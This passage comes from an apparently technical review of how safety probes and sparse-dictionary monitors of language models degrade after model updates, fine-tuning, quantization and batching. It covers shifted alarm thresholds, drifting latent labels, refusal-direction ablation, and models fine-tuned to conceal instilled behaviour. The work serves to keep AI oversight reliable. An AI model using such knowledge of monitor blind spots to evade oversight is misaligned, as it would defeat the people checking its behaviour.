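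In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports something close to the 90° case. Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes had decayed to near chance in all three runs. The information had survived, because Dingeto could restore the probes by realignment. This means running the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fitting a map between their activations, and using it to convert the new activations into the old model's coordinates. The map needed about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. Duan also repaired degraded probes by realignment.

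The change in Dingeto's models was more complicated than the one in the toy example. A map restricted to pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that could also stretch or skew the activations, in between 16 and 64 directions.

Dingeto also found that fine-tuning can erase the signal a probe reads. In one experiment, Dingeto trained a 160-million-parameter model with an extra objective that made 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations. New probes for these words reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text without that objective. Newly trained probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85 after 250 steps and 0.79 to 0.81 after 2,000 steps, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 for a model that never had the extra training. Realignment could not have fully restored the old probes, because even new probes could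 no longer detect the words as well.

This matters for any developer who trains a model to keep some property readable. The added signal faded quickly once the extra objective was removed, because little in the model depended on it. When Dingeto applied the objective at every tenth step of fine-tuning, most of the signal remained.

### Large rotations with little loss

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Marios Tsatsos, at first seems to contradict these results. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek prepared with its larger R1 model.

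In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and chat training rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. Yet the frozen probes separated safe from unsafe prompts about as well as before. On the XSTest prompts, their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 after distillation and by −0.006 to +0.027 after chat training.

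One reason is that a rotation of 30° costs less than it sounds. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two means in units of that spread. Then

AUROC = F(d/√2)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the activations in each class are spread equally in all directions, a rotation by θ multiplies d by cos θ. At 30° the probe keeps 87% of its separation, and an AUROC of 0.90 falls only to about 0.87.

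Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the measured angles. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weights, so movement in other directions doesn't affect it. The direction of the rotation therefore matters as well as its size. In the toy example, the rotation damaged the frozen probe's ranking by bringing large, unrelated variation into the score. If the second number were 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 4 or −4, a 30° rotation would leave the ranking perfect.

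The updated models also separated the classes slightly better than the base models did, which offset part of the loss. The frozen probe scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower than a new probe trained on the updated model. A moderate decline is still possible, because the 95% interval for the change in one distilled model extends to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow.

An angle alone doesn't determine how much a probe loses, so Dingeto's and Tsatsos's findings can both be true. Dingeto's small models were still changing a great deal, in ways that a rotation doesn't fully describe. Tsatsos studied finished models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and earlier research that Tsatsos reviews suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a finished model has already learned. The angle also isn't a useful warning sign, because distillation rotated 38 other directions by comparable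 amounts. Tsatsos built those directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". To learn whether a probe still ranks well, a developer should measure its AUROC on the new model.

Tsatsos and Duan also agree more than their headline results suggest. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, the dataset Duan used for refusal-compliance probes, the most stable of Duan's four probe types. Neither result is much evidence about probes for personal data, which Tsatsos did not test.

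The formula also accounts for part of the difference between Duan's targets. The lower a target's starting AUROC, the more fragile it was. Suppose an update removes a fifth of every probe's separation. A probe that starts at 0.993 falls by about 0.02, and one that starts at 0.848 falls by about 0.05, so only the second counts as a large drop. This can't explain the whole difference, because Duan's median changes, converted in the same way, imply that the personal-data probes kept roughly two-thirds of their separation and the refusal-compliance probes about nine-tenths. Still, a small fall from a very high AUROC can reflect a substantial loss of separation.

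### From base model to finished product

Developers usually turn a base model into a product by fine-tuning it on example answers, then on preferences between better and worse answers. They often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Fine-tuning on example answers seems to move probe directions most.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and compares their directions across these stages in the Olmo models. The directions after the three later stages were almost identical, with angles under 4° (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). The base model's direction differed from them by about 44° in the 7B model and 34° in the 32B model. In these models, a probe fitted after the first of the three later stages would therefore probably still work after the other two, while a probe fitted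 on the base model would be at more risk of failing.

New probes trained at each stage show no sign that post-training erases the information they read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of new probes for information in the prompt rose from 0.787 on the OLMo-2-7B base model to 0.953 after the first stage, then levelled off. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar gain for OLMo-3, where new probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on every post-trained version than on the base model. Post-training can therefore make a property easier for a new probe to read while moving it away from what an old probe reads.

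A short round of fine-tuning can move the direction a probe reads. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the direction associated with refusal in three models during ten passes of fine-tuning on reasoning and dialogue data. The direction drifted throughout, but the largest shift came early, some of it within the first pass. In all three models, the direction drifted strongly in the layers nearest the output.

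Reinforcement learning by itself may move activations very little. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models that other researchers had trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos cautions against generalizing from models that barely changed to reinforcement learning as a whole, and the heavy training that companies now use could have larger effects.

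Moving from the base model to the chat model reduced probe performance more in Das and Fioretto's tests than in Tsatsos's. When they applied probes from the Qwen2.5-7B base model to its chat version, accuracy fell at most layers, although the probes still worked well at several later layers. They advise retraining after any fine-tuning, since their probes take little compute to train. The results may differ partly because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. The probes also have different targets. Das and Fioretto's concern privacy, as do Duan's most fragile probes.

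A fall in AUROC may sometimes mean that the model's beliefs have changed and the probe still reads them correctly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted probes for truth on unmodified models, then fine-tuned the models on invented documents and tested the probes on statements about whether people, companies and other things exist. On Qwen3-14B, the AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. But the training had also changed the model's answers, raising the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. A probe that reads what the model treats as true should then disagree with labels based on the actual world, so the old labels can be wrong for a monitor of the model's beliefs even though the text is the same.

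In the same study, the method of updating made a large difference. When Nutter and colleagues learned the weight change on the base model and then added it to the chat model, the AUROC fell only to 0.75. After further training taught the models to conceal the behaviour the documents had instilled, the AUROC rose to 0.83 with this method and 0.75 with the direct one. On Llama-3.3-70B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout. A developer therefore can't add up the losses from successive updates, because a later update may reverse part of an earlier loss.

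### Rounding errors in serving

Activations can change even when the weights stay the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Since computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different result. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for three models, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and three numerical formats. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam.

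For probes that read the prompt, these changes moved accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points and altered only 0.076% of individual verdicts. Shire and Kim similarly found near-identical false-positive rates on two graphics processors.

Probes that read generated text were less consistent. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs of the same model on the same prompt. Nearly all of these differences came from changes in the text. When a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs had diverged in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged and in about 0.15%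 where they matched.

The ranking was almost unaffected, with AUROC moving by at most 0.0005, because the changed verdicts were split nearly evenly between the two classes. Overall accuracy also did not reflect most of the changes. At the twentieth token it moved by 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. An operator who needs to reproduce a particular decision, such as to review why a probe flagged a user, should store the generated text and rerun the probe on it.

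Khatri's tasks are easier than most safety monitoring, and Khatri expects probes that run at low false-positive rates on harder cases to be more sensitive. One configuration failed because Gemma-3-4B produces some activations too large for the 16-bit format float16, and 80% of the stored results were not valid numbers. In most programming languages, comparing an invalid number with a threshold returns "false", so a probe on those activations would raise no alarms.

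## Why can a probe rank well and still raise the wrong number of alarms?

Most of the results above describe how well a frozen probe ranks prompts after an update. The number of alarms someone has to handle depends on how many scores reach the threshold T, which AUROC does not measure.

### How a small shift changes the alarm rate

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold T of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts. Harmful scores have the same standard deviation and a mean of 3. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way and T stays at 2.326.

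| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.1, then add 0.5 | 4.8% | 91% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |

If the probe's scores shift upward by half a standard deviation, false alarms more than triple, and a slight increase in spread adds still more. A downward shift of the same size is probably more dangerous. Three-quarters of the false alarms disappear, which the operator might welcome, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses rises from 25% to 43%.

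An upward shift in benign scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is strict, because few benign scores lie above a strict threshold and many lie just below it. The same upward shift of 0.5 multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8.

Varshney (2026) demonstrates the effect on artificial scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above guessing. Attenuation, in which the signal weakens relative to unrelated variation, changed AUROC by up to 0.13. An AUROC check can therefore detect attenuation but not a pure shift. Because the scores are artificial, these tests can't show how often real updates cause either problem.

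### Frozen thresholds across 16 updates

Shire and Kim measured this on real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the new model. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 main test cells. They chose the layer using only the old model, trained five probes per cell, and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and one for testing it. They count a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

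In the first phase of the study, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine cells. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine cells and fell by at least half in one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells. The table shows half of the cells, and its first four rows come from the first phase.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old, at a 1% target | Same, at a 5% target | Harmful prompts flagged at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
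|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned stage | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
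| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Tulu 3 8B, second-last to last training stage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise came when Mistral-7B went from base model to chat model, and the probe's false-positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table shows a 17.4-fold rise, not 15-fold, because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from each split of the data.) In a stream of a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, the base model's probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 396 harmful prompts. The chat model's probe would raise about 151,000 false alarms and catch 791 harmful prompts, so the share of flags that are correct would fall from 3.8%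 to 0.5%.

Detection rose in all ten cells where false positives at least doubled, as in the toy example. The probe ranks prompts in almost the same way, so detection rose because the threshold had in effect become looser, not because the probe had improved.

The probe became more permissive in only one case, the update of Mistral's chat model from v0.1 to v0.2, which changed how the model encodes positions. Detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365, so the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing almost two-thirds, while AUROC fell by only 0.004. We can't tell from one case how common such failures are, but a released update can cause one.

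### How solid are the counts?

Shire and Kim fixed the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing some of the first-phase scores, and several cells lie near those cutoffs. In four of the ten cells where the rate at least doubled on average, the ratio's range across divisions of the data includes 2. The large rises do not depend on the cutoff; for Mistral's move from base to chat, the ratio ranged from 10 to 33.

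At a 5% target, false positives at least doubled in five cells, compared with ten at the 1% target, and the same Mistral release still cut them sharply. The other five cells had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at the 1% target and between 1.6 and 1.8 at the 5% target, so their false positives still rose substantially. The normal example predicts this pattern, since a given shift multiplies a small rate more than a large one.

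Another of Shire and Kim's tests, however, shows that a looser target isn't necessarily safer. A threshold set on 1,000 prompts will miss its target somewhat on new prompts even if the model never changes, so they tested whether the updated model missed by more than the old one did. At a 1% target, the excess was clear for only two of the seven first-phase updates on their main dataset, but at 5% it was clear for six. Chance misses are smaller at 5%, because about 50 prompts determine the threshold instead of ten, but Shire and Kim found that this doesn't account for the difference, which they leave unexplained. Developers therefore need to recheck at the target rate they actually use.

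The results extend beyond linear probes. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network instead, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells. However, all the models were open-weight and had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence of the effect's size in the largest commercial models.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

The phase that turned a base model into a chat model had eight damaged cells, and the phase that updated a chat model had three. The phases differed in several other ways, so the difference in counts isn't enough to show that the first kind of change is more disruptive.

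Every first-phase update started from a base model, and six of the seven ended in a chat model. Both versions read the prompt without a chat template, and the probe averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens. Most cells used the Aegis 2.0 dataset. In the second phase, almost every model was already fine-tuned and read prompts in its own chat template. The probe averaged activations over only the tokens of the user's message, and all the data came from WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim chose the second set of updates by a rule they had written down in advance, but no written rule survives for the first set.

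Whether a model update makes a probe raise too many alarms or too few can depend on how the probe reads the model. When Shire and Kim used the activation at the last position of the chat template instead of an average, the false-positive rate at least halved for the Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat updates, which hadn't happened for either with the average. For OLMo-2's first fine-tuning stage, the rate no longer doubled. They also selected new layers and probe settings for this test, so the choice of token may not be the only cause. Either way, a developer can't use one probe's results to tell whether the same update will make a different probe raise too many alarms or too few.

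Some separate evidence suggests that early training stages change the false-positive rate more than later ones. In the second phase, the four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 multiplied the rate by 0.78 to 1.06, while OLMo-2's first step multiplied it by 5.9. That first step also introduced the chat template, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training stage. Shire and Kim describe a similar result in *The Base Case*, an anonymous October 2026 submission on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. It keeps a threshold fixed at the value set for a 5% false-positive rate and finds that rankings hold up but the actual rate drifts. The drift is smaller when the starting model has already had post-training.

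### Some benign prompts are affected more than others

An overall false-positive rate can stay near its target while the rate for one kind of benign prompt rises sharply. Shire and Kim also ran their frozen probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which are worded like unsafe requests. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 1.2 times as many benign prompts in the main test set as before, but 2.2 times as many of the safe XSTest prompts. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the move from the base model to the chat model raised the share of safe XSTest prompts flagged from 5.3% to 48.0%.

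*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports the same problem in distilled reasoning models. On a separate set of prompts, the transferred probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, which is evidence that they still rank well. But at their default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Nobody had set that threshold for a particular false-positive rate, so the absolute rates don't predict how often a tuned product would raise false alarms. The increase does show that reusing a probe and reusing its threshold are separate decisions.

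### Mean and spread explain most of the change

Shire and Kim tested whether two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores, are enough to account for the change in the false-positive rate. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be their values on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ their values on the new one. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score s and gives it the new score

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

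It then counts how many of these modelled scores reach the old threshold. In the example above, μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1, μ₁ is 0.5 and σ₁ is 1.1. An old score of 1.7, well below the threshold of 2.326, becomes 2.37 and triggers an alarm. All old scores of at least 1.66 now trigger alarms, and they make up 4.8% of a standard normal distribution. The calculation doesn't require real scores to be normally distributed, because it only shifts and stretches the distribution of old scores.

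Shire and Kim registered predictions about how well this would work before seeing any second-phase results. They tested nine updates at seven layer settings each, for 63 combinations. In 90.5% of these, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these cells hardly changed. In 41 of the 63, the real false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its old value, so a model that always predicted "no change" would have scored 65%. The other 22 cells are a harder test. The two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77.3% of them, compared with 40.9% for a simpler version that allowed a shift but no change in spread. In the first phase, where far more cells moved, the corresponding figures were 85.8% and 26.7%. The model therefore needs both the shift and the change in spread,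 which together account for most of the change in the false-positive rate.

The model can explain a change only after the fact, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running the same benign prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim used the idea to build a practical check that estimates the new rate from stored benign prompts alone. Neither calculation uses harmful prompts, so neither can measure how much detection has changed.

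### Safety fine-tuning moved the threshold more

Public releases bundle many changes, so Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves. They trained LoRA adapters on three datasets: Alpaca, which contains general instructions, and two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested each after 25, 100 and 400 training steps. HH-harmless contains some of the test prompts, so comparing PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca is cleaner.

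After training on Alpaca, the frozen threshold's false-positive rate missed its target by a typical factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across layers. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, it missed by a factor of about 10 at 25 steps and about 5 at 100. Shire and Kim predicted before running the comparison that safety training would do more damage at all three training lengths, and it did.

One reason may be that training can move the activations of benign prompts along the probe's direction. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average benign activation had moved 51 units, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. It moved only about 2 units along the probe's direction, but this was enough to push many benign prompts over the threshold. Training on Alpaca moved the average by 29 units, with almost no movement along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training shifts benign prompts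 towards what the probe classifies as harmful, though they present this as an interpretation that has not been demonstrated. If they are right, a developer who trains a model to be more cautious should expect its harmfulness probe to raise more false alarms.

They had also predicted that damage would grow with training, but it did not. The miss was largest after 25 steps for all three datasets. The benign activations had also moved furthest by then, and later training brought them partway back. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact pattern could be specific to those runs. Still, a developer has no reason to skip a recheck because a fine-tune was short.

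Deliberately harmful fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which removed nearly all of their refusals. Probes fitted on the original models still had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 test cells. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones after they had stopped refusing them, and a probe could have served as a backup. But at the original threshold, accuracy was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the cells, which made that threshold close to useless there. Accuracy was lower where the average score had moved further (a rank correlation of −0.80).

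### An unexplained disagreement about AUROC

Shire and Kim agree with Duan that fine-tuning can make a frozen probe unreliable, but they disagree with him about what goes wrong. Duan found a median fall in AUROC of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning, while the median across Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs was about 0.009. Averaged over the five probes, none of those nine runs counts as stale by Duan's criteria, although the worst, an HH-harmless run with a fall of 0.047, comes close.

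A third study's results are closer to Duan's. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's setup on two Qwen2.5 models. They focus mainly on an "anchored" probe, which measures the angles between an activation and the activations from a fixed set of example prompts. It withstood updates better than a standard probe. Shire and Kim quote the study's results for the standard probes, whose AUROC fell by an average of 0.051 to 0.097 after LoRA. Yet those probes were trained on XSTest, the dataset behind the most stable of Duan's four targets, so the choice of dataset alone can't explain why the studies differ.

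Shire and Kim say they can't separate the effects of model, data, task and amount of training, and they leave the disagreement unexplained. Their results contain two clues, and the first is the choice of layer. They report the layer that worked best on the old model, whereas Duan's figures cover six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 after the first-phase updates, or 0.157 with a weaker penalty on large probe weights. Layer choice probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because in eight of ten cases even the worst layer lost less than 0.05.

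The other clue is that Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's read an average over many tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last position, OLMo-2's first fine-tuning stage lowered AUROC by 0.048, whereas with averaging it had raised AUROC by 0.003. Averaging may cancel out some of the disturbance that an update causes at any single token. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of probe on the same models, layers and data.

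AUROC can also understate how much a probe's ranking has worsened at strict thresholds. Duan measured the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches at a 1% false-positive rate. For probes of harmful requests, this share fell by a median of 10 percentage points across all updates, while AUROC fell by a median of 0.024. For probes of high-stakes situations, the median falls were 11.7 points and 0.014. Because the false-positive rate was fixed, these losses would remain after a developer corrected the threshold.

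Resetting the threshold will fix most of the problem if an update has mainly shifted the scores, as in most of Shire and Kim's cells, but not if it has also weakened the ranking, as in many of Duan's. In Varshney's artificial tests, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to attenuation. A developer with stored, labelled prompts can find out which case applies by running them through the new model and measuring the AUROC and the two error rates at the current threshold.

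## Do sparse dictionaries go out of date too?

A frozen dictionary is harder to check than a frozen probe, which produces one score that a developer can evaluate with an AUROC and two error rates. The dictionary produces thousands of latents, each with its own label, and no single number shows whether it still works. After a model update or a change in traffic, the dictionary may reconstruct activations less accurately, or its latents may stop matching their labels. The new traffic may also contain concepts that the dictionary has no latent for.

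### Measuring reconstruction, labels and coverage

The usual measure of reconstruction is unexplained variance. For a sample of activations with mean ā, it is

U = Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

U is 0 if the dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, and 1 if it does no better than returning the mean activation each time. Even a small error can distort information the model uses, so researchers also replace a with â, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. They also count the active latents, because if a token that used to activate 50 latents now activates 80, there is more to interpret.

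Researchers often convert the spliced loss into a percentage "recovered", where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with the activation set to zero. This scale makes mediocre reconstructions look good. In a 2024 test on Mistral-7B, the normal loss was 1.70 and the loss with the activation set to zero was 10.37. A spliced loss of 2.13, a quarter higher than normal, would count as 95% recovered.

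None of these measures involves the labels. To test a label, a developer needs new texts both with and without the labelled concept. The latent's miss rate is the share of texts with the concept where it doesn't fire, and its false-firing rate is the share of texts without the concept where it does.

Coverage is harder to measure. High unexplained variance on one kind of text suggests that the dictionary lacks latents for it. But a rare concept contributes so little to the average that the dictionary can lack a latent for it even when unexplained variance is low.

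The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends testing reconstruction, recovery of known concepts and preservation of the model's behaviour separately. An experiment in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) supports this. Its dictionaries had an advantage in reconstruction, but in all 18 settings their best single latent was worse at identifying classes of text than the best single coordinate of the raw activation. The gap in AUROC ranged from 0.0002 to 0.18.

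### Reconstruction usually survives fine-tuning

In 2024, researchers tested whether dictionaries still work without retraining after a model is updated. Dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations well. Replacing the original activations with these reconstructions gave a loss close to that from dictionaries trained on the chat models. Dictionaries trained on the base version of the first Gemma 2B model failed on its chat version, whose weights were unusually far from the base weights. The dictionaries also did very badly on a few unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. These were less than 1% of activations, but the errors spread through later layers, so the researchers excluded these activations from most of their results.

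Another project that year found that a Gemma-2b dictionary worked markedly worse on a version of the model fine-tuned on Python code, while a Mistral-7B dictionary worked almost as well on a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral, so comparing raw activations would have indicated which dictionary was likely to degrade. The Gemma test was also harder, because the Python model was fine-tuned from the chat version, while the dictionary was trained on the base version.

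In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained dictionaries on base models reading web text, then changed the text and the model one at a time. Switching to chat text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, while then switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries got only slightly worse with either change, which the team attributes to Qwen's original training data containing a lot of conversation.

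### The same latents can fire on different things

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary's labels still hold after a model update. Suppose a dictionary has two latents, "violence" with direction (1, 0) and "medicine" with direction (0, 1). In the old model, a violent text produces the activation (5, 0). After an update, the same text produces (0, 5). The dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, each with one active latent, but the violent text now activates the "medicine" latent.

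Galichin and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. The dictionary still rebuilt the chat activations fairly well, but often with different latents. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that means about 18 to 67 were the same. These figures cover the tokens that changed most, so the overlap on ordinary tokens is probably higher.

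The team then studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked the latents for the base and chat models separately, by how much more strongly each latent fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The two top-64 lists had only five latents in common. They next used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, and removed that direction from the chat model. The share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's latents, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

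A developer who had used the base model to choose latents for detecting harmful requests would therefore have been monitoring mostly the wrong ones after chat training. Some of the difference may come from the input format, because the chat model received the instructions in its chat template and the base model received them in a plainer format.

Latents can also change a lot when raw activations seem almost unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and compared activations before and after. At layer 22, after training on 2,000 logical-reasoning examples, the cosine similarity was 0.960 between raw activations but only 0.557 between their sparse codes. After training on refusals, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Even 50 examples of tool calling lowered the similarity of the sparse codes to 0.873, though that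 test used only 13 held-out examples.

Part of the explanation is that two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A dictionary can also amplify a small change, because many encoders set a latent to zero when its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the input falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the latent's output falls from 2.1 to 0. Chopra's results are evidence that the latents changed, but they don't measure how many labels became wrong.

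This limits how far a developer can rely on the 2024 comparison of raw activations. The comparison predicted reconstruction failures fairly well, but high similarity between activations doesn't show that the latents are unchanged.

### Quantization blurs latents

Duan found that quantization did almost no harm to frozen probes, but Duan's separate paper, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), reports more harm to frozen dictionaries. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantized models and calculated the correlation between each latent's activations in the two. Duan counts a latent as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, along with the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

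| Bits per weight | Correlation above 0.9 | Between 0.5 and 0.9 | Below 0.5 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly half the latents no longer count as surviving, although perplexity is only 4% worse, so a team that approved the quantized model on perplexity alone would not notice the loss. The apparent improvement at 7 bits means little, because the unquantized model's perplexity was 459 under this test and 46 under a better one, both high for a model of this size.

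The contrast with the probe results probably has several causes. Duan rounded each weight to the nearest available value, which is cruder than the methods most deployed models use. The cutoff of 0.9 is also strict. On a smaller model at 6 bits, 62% of latents survived at that cutoff and 80% at 0.8. A probe also adds up evidence from a whole activation, so small errors can cancel, while each latent is judged on its own. At 8 bits, little changes in either set of results.

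Duan could predict from the original model alone which latents would survive quantization. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of latents by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Before quantizing, a developer could use peak activation to choose latents that are more likely to survive. However, Duan counted only latents that fire on more than one token in 1,000, which left out more than half of Gemma's dictionary. These percentages might therefore exclude latents for rare things, such as instructions for making a weapon.

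### Labels on new languages, formats and agents

Some labels are unreliable even before the traffic or model changes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used language models to write new text resembling the examples that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired. Many latents with clear labels often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new text resembled the original examples. On average, latents were also less reliable in larger dictionaries. A recheck therefore needs to compare the miss rate on new traffic with the one from validation, since a high miss rate may predate the change.

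New languages raise the miss rate further. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this on Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in two alphabets, and software can convert text from one to the other without changing the words. The study selected latents that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. The table shows how often these latents missed the same content in other forms.

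| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so it probably exaggerates the gap between them and Serbian. It doesn't favour either Serbian script, and at layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text with identical words. One latent labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Readers can't tell from a label that such gaps exist. The study did not check whether a related latent sometimes fires instead.

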